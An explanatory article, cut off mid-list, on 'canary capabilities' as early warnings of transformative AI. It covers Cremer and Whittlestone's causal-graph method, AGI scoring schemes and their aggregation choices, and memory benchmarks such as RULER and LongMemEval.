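# Benchmarks and metrics for canary capabilities in AI

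## What is a canary capability?

A canary capability is a milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) that many later milestones depend on, or that is a bottleneck for an important one, so progress on it gives early warning of larger change. The name comes from the canaries that miners took into coal mines, where a collapsing bird warned them of bad air. Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge developed the idea in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), which proposed a method for finding such milestones, and revised the method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). The word "canary" has two unrelated uses in AI evaluation. Test-makers plant unique marker strings called canaries in their files to detect later whether the files ended up in a system's training data, and RAND's *Canary* is a joint project in which the research institute and the evaluation group METR assess the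 risks of new AI systems before release.

A canary is meant to give warning of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are large and hard to reverse. Cremer and Whittlestone's examples include software that manages safety-critical infrastructure, language models that corrupt the supply of information online, and systems that take over much of the work people are paid for. Because the term is so broad, each canary has to be chosen for a particular event, and a good warning sign for the automation of one trade may be useless as a warning of something else.

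For their own trial, Cremer and Whittlestone chose high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Surveys often set a higher bar. Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, published in 2018, described HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An average adult cannot do the work of a surgeon or a patent lawyer, so the second definition is much more demanding, and a date predicted for one does not apply to the other. Cremer and Whittlestone were themselves inconsistent in 2020. Their main text used the average adult, but a footnote described the cognitive ability to do every task better than human workers. In 2021 they kept only the average adult.

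A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A metric is the number computed from the results, such as the share of tasks solved. If a school history exam is the benchmark, the percentage mark is the metric. Nobody can directly observe a pupil's grasp of history, so the mark is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of one that cannot be measured. Most capabilities proposed as canaries cannot be directly observed either, so they also need proxy metrics.

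### Etzioni's list

Cremer and Whittlestone took the word "canary" from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In February 2020 he published a short article in *MIT Technology Review* called "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He argued against writers such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who hold that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could threaten human survival. Etzioni thought it better to ask what would alert people that such a system was near. A critic on the forum LessWrong reprinted his answer in full, with objections between the paragraphs, in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*.

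Etzioni first ruled out the Turing test and victories at games such as Go and poker as canaries. A machine passes the Turing test when a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. He argued that human-level AI has already arrived by then, so the test comes too late to serve as a warning. In his view, most of the intelligence behind the game victories came from the engineers who framed the problem and designed the solution, which is why extending a success at one game to anything else took years of work.

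He then named four canaries. He gave the most explanation for the first, the automatic formulation of learning problems. For example, a teenager who wants to be independent decides to learn to drive, signs up for lessons, notices that parallel parking is a weak spot and works on the angle. Machines in 2020 did none of this framing; people defined the problem and supplied the data, and the machines did the statistics. The other canaries were self-driving cars that drive as well as people do, AI doctors that can interview patients and consult colleagues in addition to reading scans, and limited versions of the Turing test.

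His example of the limited Turing test was a question to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. To give one, a system has to work out that "it" means the trophy. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed sets of such sentences, known as Winograd schemas, so this canary was already a benchmark, with the share of pronouns resolved correctly as its metric. A commenter on the LessWrong post reported that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had raised the best score for language models from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Another replied that human-level accuracy on the schemas would impress him far less than a pass in a full Turing test run by an expert, because such a narrow format is easier to game. The figures are second-hand, but the same disagreement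 over a proxy metric has recurred with almost every benchmark built since.

The critic mainly objected to the list because Etzioni had dismissed others as speculative and then relied on his own intuition about the order in which technologies would arrive. That seems fair. Etzioni was confident that these four achievements would leave ample time to prepare, but the article contains no argument that they would come before human-level AI by any particular margin.

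Most of Etzioni's canaries also differ in kind from the ones that came later. On his view, nobody could build a self-driving car unless the field had already solved something general, so the car is a symptom of that progress, if it is a warning at all. It does not itself make an AI doctor possible. Cremer and Whittlestone looked for earlier capabilities that would help cause later ones.

### What surveys and progress trackers left out

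Before 2020, one source of evidence about where AI was heading was the expert survey. Seth Baum and colleagues had asked when AI would pass the Turing test, pass third grade, do Nobel-quality work and become superhuman. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, had asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Cremer and Whittlestone doubted the answers because the questions were often ambiguous and the respondents had no training in quantitative forecasting. More fundamentally, they objected that even a reliable survey yields only a range of dates. It cannot show why one expert expects HLMI decades before another, what evidence would change either one's mind, or what to look out for in the meantime.

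The other material came from projects that track progress as it happens, including Stanford's AI Index, the annual *State of AI Report*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's measurement project and the website Papers with Code. These projects had many near-term indicators but no systematic way to tell which mattered. For example, they reported rising scores in both image labelling and translation, but offered no guidance to a government with time to follow only one.

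The proposal was to connect the two by working back from the large event to the present-day research that bears on it. This works only if capabilities arrive in some order, with some making others possible. Cremer and Whittlestone offer two precedents. Some researchers think that a musical protolanguage made grammar possible in early humans. In AI, many-layered networks and stochastic gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors) arguably enabled unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Both precedents are plausible and make it likely that enabling capabilities exist, but because they were recognized in hindsight, they don't show whether anyone can identify one in advance.

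### The method

The researchers first choose an event, which could be a technology such as HLMI, an application such as flexible robotics, or an impact such as the automation of half of all jobs. They then ask experts for the milestones leading to it. Cremer and Whittlestone want the experts to include computer scientists as well as psychologists, philosophers, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal cognition, who they say know the order in which abilities develop in children and animals. They also want the questions to match each expert's knowledge. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of how to reach human-level AI, but they know well where the methods they use every day fail, and psychologists can say which human capacities machines seem to lack. The researchers turn each limitation into a milestone, and ideally survey a wider group to check which milestones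 people agree on.

Next the experts draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a node, and an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group can choose a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone favoured fuzzy cognitive maps, in which each node has a value between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the capability is present, and each arrow can have a weight for the strength of the influence. If the arrows have weights, a computer can raise the value of one node and trace the effect through the rest. By 2021 they were more neutral about using numbers, which they thought might make answers to very high-level questions seem more certain than they are. If experts disagree about an arrow, they discuss it with a mediator and, if that fails, vote.

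The last step is to pick out the canaries. In the 2020 version, these are the nodes with the most outgoing arrows, since progress there should spread furthest. The 2021 version adds bottlenecks, which are nodes that restrict access to a highly significant later milestone when no other path leads to it. Counting arrows alone would miss a capability with a single outgoing arrow, even if that arrow led to the one milestone that everything else depends on. The experts decide how many arrows are enough and how significant a blocked milestone must be. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest setting the threshold low, because they think it better to put a little too much effort into watching false canaries than to miss a real one.

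They illustrate the bottleneck idea with a hypothetical case, the manipulation of voters by software, for which no interviews were held. The first interviews would be with campaign managers and consultants who try to sway opinion online, since they know what holds them back. If they said that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot, language ability would be the bottleneck. A second group, of language-processing researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists, would then map the milestones that lead to more convincing bots. Sentiment analysis, the detection of feeling in text, might turn out to be a canary.

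### The trial

For HLMI, Cremer had actually interviewed 25 experts: nine in machine learning, five in computer science with a specialism in AI, three in the philosophy of mind and AI, two each in cognitive psychology and mathematics, and one each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. They worked in universities and industry and were at various career stages. More than half were computer scientists of some kind, so the sample included a larger share of people from the field itself than the method recommends.

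The interviews were loosely structured. Opening questions included what the expert thought deep learning would never be able to do and whether they saw limitations that others seemed to miss. (Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It was and still is the dominant approach in AI.) Each expert then named the biggest obstacles between deep learning and HLMI. Cremer and Whittlestone rewrote the answers as 34 milestones, keeping each expert's own terms.

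The resulting milestones vary widely. Some are abilities that infants have, such as object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Others are skills that benchmarks already covered in 2020, such as reading comprehension and answering questions about pictures. The list also includes conscious perception and interpretability, though the latter is really human researchers' ability to understand a network's inner workings. Because the list keeps the experts' wording, several entries may describe the same problem, as Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge.

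They then drew the graph themselves, without the panel of experts the method calls for. Its arrows are unweighted and show only helpful influence. They called the results preliminary and the graph one of many possible mappings. One chain in the graph runs from forming abstract concepts, to accounting for things that cannot be observed, to reasoning about causes.

In 2020 two nodes stood out as candidates because of their outgoing arrows: symbol-like representations and flexible memory. Symbol-like representation is the ability to build abstract, discrete and disentangled descriptions of an input. A disentangled description keeps the components of what the system observes separate, so a system that has seen red squares and blue circles can recognise a red circle. Such descriptions also permit variable binding, which is attaching a value or role to a placeholder so that one rule works for any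 content. For example, "if X is taller than Y, then Y is shorter than X" works for any pair. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that symbol-like representations underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Flexible memory is the ability to store, recognise, update and re-use knowledge in new settings.

The 2021 paper renames the first candidate, keeps flexible memory, and adds a third, positing unobservables. Cremer and Whittlestone define this as the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as how many things there are or what somebody intends. They link it to causal reasoning but, unlike with the other two candidates, do not list the abilities that depend on it.

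### Flexible memory, arrow by arrow

They give reasons for only one part of the graph, flexible memory. It has one incoming arrow and five outgoing ones, and a software agent that handles a company's invoices for a year can illustrate all six.

The arrow into memory comes from representation. An agent cannot keep every pixel of every document it has seen, so it must compress its experience to store it, and compressed descriptions are abstract. One candidate canary therefore depends on the other, and if the graph is right, progress on representations should appear before progress on memory.

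An outgoing arrow leads to reinterpretation, the ability to revise old data in light of new data without retraining from scratch. For example, if the agent learns in June that two suppliers merged in January, it has to find the earlier records and change how it interprets them. Two more arrows lead to learning from dynamic data and to continual learning, both because an agent must store what it knew, retrieve the right piece and modify it as new material comes in.

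The arrow to brittle environments covers irregular, complex settings with unclear rewards and slow feedback. An agent that grants a customer easier terms in spring may not learn until winter whether this was wise. It must remember what it did and what followed, and keep updating its best guess about what works. The remaining arrow leads to analogical reasoning. To see that a dispute over freight charges resembles an older one over software licences, the agent needs an abstract description of the older case and a way to retrieve it at the right moment.

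Each step is sensible, but the reasons support a weaker claim than the graph's arrows represent. They all take the form "this ability requires memory", whereas an arrow is supposed to mean that progress on memory makes progress on the other ability more likely. Meeting one requirement may not help if something else is also missing. For example, an agent with an excellent memory may still fail at slow-feedback tasks because it cannot tell which of its actions brought the reward.

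The number of arrows also depends on how the milestones are labelled. The experts describe continual learning as learning "continuously as new data is acquired", and learning from dynamic data as learning "from a continually changing stream of data". If these are the same milestone, flexible memory would have one fewer arrow. Conversely, the graph merges representation, variable binding and disentanglement into a single node, which has the arrows of all three. Different labels might have changed the ranking, and a larger group of experts could have tested this.

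Cremer and Whittlestone intended the trial to prepare a full study with a broader range of experts. In 2020, they also listed what to do once canaries are found: flag new publications on them automatically, open forecasting questions about them on a prediction platform such as Metaculus, and consult experts again as evidence comes in. They also wanted research into the arrows, such as how far better memory structures improve performance in brittle environments. They proposed metrics and benchmarks for progress on the canaries but specified no tasks or scoring rule for either candidate.

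## How is an abstract capability turned into a score?

To turn an abstract capability into a score, researchers define it, split it into narrower abilities, write tasks that isolate each one and choose a rule for marking the answers. They then give the same tasks to people, combine the results and state how uncertain the score is. Cremer and Whittlestone specified almost none of these steps for their canaries. Two groups have since worked through them for a larger target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely used term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores two language models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets out a stricter procedure but does not score any real system.

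### Defining and dividing the capability

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. This is a higher standard than Cremer and Whittlestone's definition of HLMI, which uses the average adult. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill. They also leave out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

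The parts come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it by giving many tests to many people and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, but scores on some tests are much more closely related than others, and psychologists infer that those tests draw on a shared ability. The resulting map has three layers, with a general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. McGrew also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*.

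Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the broad abilities to ten domains. They left out smell, touch and bodily movement, merged several kinds of speed into one domain, and split long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in McGrew's list, into two. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, so the split doubles the weight of long-term memory. The number of arrows in Cremer and Whittlestone's graph had the same problem, because it depended on how the milestones were labelled.

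Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (including planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking). Problem solving and social cognition are composites that use several of these faculties.

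The two lists overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues' CHC-based scheme has no separate domains for attention and metacognition. It does have one for speed, which Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. A factual question about history counts towards general knowledge in one scheme and memory in the other. The finer divisions matter more for tracking canary capabilities. Flexible memory falls mostly under long-term storage in the CHC scheme and is spread over learning and memory in DeepMind's. The CHC scheme has no heading for positing unobservables. Its nearest task is theory of mind, working out what somebody else knows or believes, which is worth two points out of 100.

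### Writing and marking the tasks

A task isolates an ability if a system that has the ability passes and a system that lacks it fails. In Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, the grader tests long-term storage by asking how a draft novel ends, a day after the user showed it to the system. To test whether a system makes things up, the grader asks about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting task, in which the player sorts cards and must infer the unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

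These are task specifications with a few samples. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately published no fixed dataset. A grader can use the best tests available at the time and mark the system by hand. A high score on an existing dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient for full marks. Not fixing the dataset makes the definition harder to game and slower to go out of date, but two graders may give the same system different totals, which the group accepts. The scheme is therefore only partly a benchmark in the usual sense.

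DeepMind says that test questions should be private, so that no system has been trained on them, and that an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Each faculty should be tested with several tasks in different formats and of varying difficulty for people, because a quirk in one format can raise or lower a score. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to fill five of them: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition ran on Kaggle in March and April 2026, with $200,000 in prizes.

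*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the track winners, describes how Turn Bench, an entry on executive functions, was developed. The designer wanted games with simple rules and one clearly best strategy, so that a wrong move would point to a specific weakness. In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes midway. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, put five days into a farm that could no longer be finished in time, produced a sentence calling this a critical mistake, and kept building. In the Battle Games, two teams of three creatures fight, and the player has to discover which type beats which.

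Because long games were expensive to run, Turn Bench stops a game once the player can no longer win, and in the Farm Games it awards the win as soon as the player switches to the right strategy. The score therefore measures the decision to switch, and a model that switched and then played the rest badly would still get full credit. According to zxsimon, though, models that switched almost always went on to win.

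Isolating the ability was harder. In one Battle Game, the model Qwen3-30B found a good matchup on its third turn, spent turns re-testing the bad ones, and settled on the good one at about turn 13, just as the rules reversed. It then failed to look for a new matchup. zxsimon attributes this to a mix of poor working memory and poor flexibility. A reader would not be able to tell from a low score on the game which of the two was missing.

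Tools raise a similar difficulty. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its searching and provides little evidence about its memory. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users use the whole system anyway. They would give the human comparison group the same tools.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

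Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% overall and its successor GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Each domain in the table is worth up to ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
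| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of sound, most of vision, half of tasks that mix the senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | A third of fluency, all the marks for not making things up |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All of visual reasoning and scanning, parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetics, rhythm and music, a third of voice |
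| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and simple arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The total rose by 30 points, and 12 of those came from tasks with pictures or sound, which GPT-4 in the tested form could not handle. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing. Long-term memory and speed contributed nothing. Although the total doubled in two years, someone following flexible memory as a canary would see a zero in storage both times. The table covers models from 2023 and 2025, so it is no guide to the systems of late 2026.

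The points within a domain are also weighted. Induction, which means discovering a rule from examples, is worth four of the ten reasoning points, while adaptation is worth only one. GPT-5 could therefore fail adaptation completely and still score 70% for reasoning.

### Measuring people on the same tasks

A score of 70% means little without knowing how people score on the same test. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, 100% represents an idealized, highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension tested, which they caution is not the same as having a college degree. They did not compare the two models' total scores with those of a sample of people, so it is unclear how far below 100% an actual college graduate would score.

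Burnell and colleagues say that earlier work generally lacks robust human comparisons. They propose a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The baseline would come from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma), who would get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI. They set the educational minimum because real-world tasks draw on abilities that schooling usually develops.

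The system's score on each faculty is then converted to a percentile, the share of the sample that it outperforms. If half the people score below 60% on a memory test, a system that scores 60% is at the 50th percentile. Percentiles put faculties on a common scale, unlike raw scores, because 60% on an easy test is a different achievement from 60% on a hard one. But percentiles stop rising once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, so they can't show how far it exceeds human performance.

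Burnell and colleagues plot three such profiles, all for hypothetical systems. One system falls below the human median on some faculties, one is above the median on all ten, and one beats the best person in the sample on everything. An ordinary person would not match the second profile, because most people are above the median in some abilities and below it in others. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Because the faculties are related, the true share would be larger, though still well under half.

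Good baselines are also expensive. Turn Bench had five human testers, who all found the games quite trivial. This is enough to show that the games are not unreasonably hard, but five people are too few to calculate a percentile.

### Combining the results

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 90%. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, is zero because one score is zero. The harmonic mean, ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes low scores more heavily than the geometric mean does. The table varies the score in the weak domain and keeps the other nine at 100%.

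| Weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Using the arithmetic mean assumes that strengths make up for weaknesses at a fixed rate, so that gaining ten points in mathematics offsets losing ten in memory. Using the geometric mean assumes that every domain is indispensable and that gains count in proportion to the starting score, so that going from 1% to 2% helps as much as going from 50% to 100%. Which assumption fits depends on what the system has to do. For example, an agent that runs a company's accounts for a year needs memory from one day to the next, which is unnecessary for translating short letters.

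Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn against it in the same paper. Their example, similar to the one above, is a system with a total of 90% and zero for long-term storage, which they say would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths compensate for weaknesses at all. He uses a formula that raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with his arithmetic means of 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5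 (one point above the GPT-5 total that Hendrycks and colleagues give).

These numbers depend partly on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores exactly zero in storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a floor of about one millionth of a full score to keep the mean from becoming zero. A floor of 1%, which is just as defensible for a test marked by hand, would have given about 39% for the same profile. The floor also affects the 24%. Fourati finds support in GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%, but percentages from unrelated scales can be close by accident. More usefully, he finds that averaging within the domains also hides gaps. If the sub-scores are combined with a geometric mean, GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing drops to almost nothing.

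Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects instead to the equal weights, because they treat slowness and a failure to retain anything as equally serious. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas one that retains nothing can never build on experience. He suggests basing the weights mainly on how closely each ability is tied to g in people, with an adjustment for abilities that other abilities depend on. In his illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%.

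Reynolds's weights give long-term storage 7%, down from 10% under equal weights. Applying them to the published domain scores raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, and a system perfect in everything but storage gets 93%. His weights therefore reduce the penalty for the failure he worries about. This is probably because ties to g describe how people differ from one another, and ordinary samples include very few people with no long-term storage at all. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and wants developers to report the equal-weight total next to his. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable.

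The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, describes AI with nine indicators, released in June 2025 after five years of work. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The last two cover physical skills that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. Each indicator has a five-level scale, from very limited function at level 1 to full human capacity at level 5, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*.

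A scale of levels is coarser than a percentage, and its levels may not be evenly spaced, but each level comes with a description a non-specialist can understand. The OECD argues that even AI researchers can't tell from benchmark results alone what a system will do in real situations, and it acknowledges that the advanced levels often lack adequate tests. In a follow-up paper, the OECD compares the levels AI has reached with those an occupation requires and calculates an AI Capability Gap for that occupation. How much a weakness counts then depends on the job. This suits the canary idea better than a single overall score, because each canary has to be chosen for a particular event.

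### Stating the uncertainty

Hendrycks and colleagues give their totals as single figures. Burnell and colleagues want every estimate to come with a measure of its uncertainty, which they trace to three sources. First, the tasks may be badly worded or too alike. Second, the tasks may fail to isolate the faculty, or the system may have seen them before. A later section covers these questions of validity. Third, generative AI is partly random, so the same system can give very different answers to the same question, especially in tasks with many steps. Repeated runs can measure this randomness, but they don't correct for a bad task, which may give the same misleading result every time.

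The way a system is prompted also adds uncertainty. zxsimon treats any score as the product of the capability and the tester's success in drawing it out, and would rather test over a range of prompts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related ambiguity in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

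Reynolds is concerned that scores may not be stable over time. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first figure alone would be misleading. One check he proposes is to repeat the whole battery of tests under changed conditions, such as after a delay, and calculate the correlation between the old and new score profiles. The correlation would be low if the system's relative strengths and weaknesses had been reshuffled, but it would still be perfect if every score had fallen by half, so the check is only useful alongside the scores themselves.

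### Do AI abilities divide as human ones do?

Both frameworks take their categories from the study of people. The rationale is that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent over a century testing which abilities can be told apart. Using these categories also makes evaluators consider abilities they might otherwise ignore, such as a sense of rhythm.

The argument against it is that the evidence comes from differences between people, who all have roughly the same kind of brain. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for similar patterns among language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests. For 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores, against 40–60% in typical human studies. AI abilities may only look less divided than human ones, because newer models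 are better at nearly everything, which pushes up all the correlations, and because the models learned from overlapping data. All five benchmarks also tested knowledge, mathematics, science or programming, so long-term storage, sound and vision could not show up as separate abilities.

Krakauer grouped the models by period, using four of the benchmarks. The general factor's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. He says the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. In the larger set, the strongest pattern after the general factor separated two mathematics tests. School-level word problems went with short programming exercises, and competition problems went with graduate science questions. A human-derived scheme puts both kinds of mathematics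 in one domain. The pattern is only a hint that the boundaries may lie elsewhere, because it accounts for just 7% of the differences.

Burnell and colleagues think it is likely that some human faculties will not matter for AI, and that AI will develop others that fit none of their categories. Current systems already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some use lasers to perceive their surroundings. They judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so their framework can cover very different machines. But if a machine reaches the same score in a different way, the score may predict less about what else it can do.

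In people, g predicts job performance and success in education, so an employer can use a short test to learn something about how someone will do on tasks that were not in it. zxsimon notes that there is little comparable evidence for language models and admits that Turn Bench does not provide it. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers have not yet shown how each faculty relates to performance in real work. To find out, they would have to give the same broad set of tests to many systems of the same generation and compare the resulting profiles with how well those systems perform on the job.

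## How is memory measured?

Researchers measure an AI system's memory by giving it information, adding a lot of other material, and checking whether it can still find, combine, update or act on what it received. What a score means depends on whether the system kept the information in the model's trained weights, in the text it is currently processing, or in external storage.

### Weights, context and stores

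Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what a model learned from its training data, such as the date of the French Revolution, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model. The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, counted in tokens, which are word fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The model can use everything in the window immediately, but the next session starts with an empty one. An external store is a database or set of files where the system saves notes or transcripts. The system searches the store and copies the results into the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

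Fixed weights cannot store or update anything new, so they do not count as flexible memory, the candidate canary. A context window lets a model store, recognise, update and re-use knowledge, but only until the session ends. A system with an external store can carry knowledge from one session to the next, which makes it the most plausible example of flexible memory among current designs. A model that kept adjusting its own weights could also qualify, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a small add-on module might do this.

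Burnell and colleagues test systems with their built-in tools, so they would count a built-in store as part of the system's memory. They classify getting better through experience as learning rather than memory.

### Finding one planted sentence

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023, the tester plants one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used essays by the programmer Paul Graham as the haystack and a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" as the needle. The model passes if its answer contains the number.

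Passing the test shows that a model can find a sentence whose wording nearly matches the question. Using a long text requires this ability, but also much more. Almost all of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested in 2024 scored nearly perfectly, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

### Tracing and counting

RULER makes the search harder and adds tasks that require information from more than one sentence. In some versions, the tester plants several needles and asks for all of them. In the hardest version of the search, the whole haystack consists of other needles, so the model has to pick the right one out of thousands of near-copies.

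In the tracing task, the model reads scattered statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and must follow the chain to list every variable with the value 12345. In the counting tasks, it must name the most frequent words in a long list, which requires nearly the whole text. Another task adds irrelevant paragraphs to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

A program generates the texts and checks how many of the expected answers appear in the output. Because the numbers and variable names are invented, the model can't answer from what it learned in training. The scoring is lenient because it apparently doesn't penalise extra answers, so a model that listed every variable in the text could in principle get full marks for tracing.

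Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models did fairly well at 4,000 tokens, then lengthened the texts up to 128,000 tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the greatest length at which it stayed above a pass mark. The pass mark was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on the shortest texts. The developers of all 17 models claimed that their models could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half of the models passed at that length. The results are now dated, but the method is still useful because it separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the task. However, a pass at any length only shows that a model can use text it has been given. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that such tests leave out the writing and retrieving that a lasting memory requires.

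### Questions about long conversations

LoCoMo, published in 2024, tests memory for conversations between two people that run over many sessions. Researchers usually report results on 1,540 questions. Some can be answered from a single fact, while others require combining facts from distant parts of the conversation, reasoning about the timing of events, or adding general knowledge. A language model grades each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, as in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026).

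Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected in *LongMemEval* that LoCoMo did not test whether a system could handle updated information about a user or recall what an assistant had told the user. Their benchmark has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. It tests five abilities: extracting a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about time, handling updates, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the information.

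Human experts wrote each question and the statements needed to answer it. A language model then played the user and mentioned each statement indirectly. A user who had bought a car, for example, might ask for help with insurance. The experts edited the chats and mixed them with unrelated ones. The standard short history has about 115,000 tokens per question, and the long one has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

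GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marks the answers, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time. It follows a different rule for each type of question. When a fact has changed, a response that mentions the old value still passes if it gives the new one as the answer. A pass therefore doesn't show that the system deleted or corrected anything in its store.

Only 30 of the 500 questions test whether the system declines to answer, and a system that always says "I don't know" would pass all of them. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in Mem0, a system that stores extracted facts about the user. Mem0 declined 99.3% of questions about things the user had never mentioned. When a question contained a claim that the stored history contradicted, Mem0 gave the right correction only 14.6% of the time and usually declined instead. A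 score for declining is therefore informative only alongside a score for questions the system should have answered.

### One changed fact, step by step

In one example from *MemLens* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, the user's favourite dip changes from hummus to spinach artichoke dip. The question is "What's my favorite dip now?" With a history of 32,000 tokens, the model cosmos-reason2-8b answered "Hummus".

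A system can make this mistake even if its search works perfectly. Suppose the same item goes to RAW-RAG, a deliberately simple retrieval system from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*. It processes the item in four steps:

1. It cuts the dated conversation into overlapping pieces of 256 tokens. It then turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
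2. It turns the question into an embedding too and takes the 128 closest pieces. Both dips are likely to be among them, since both pieces are about the user's favourite dip.
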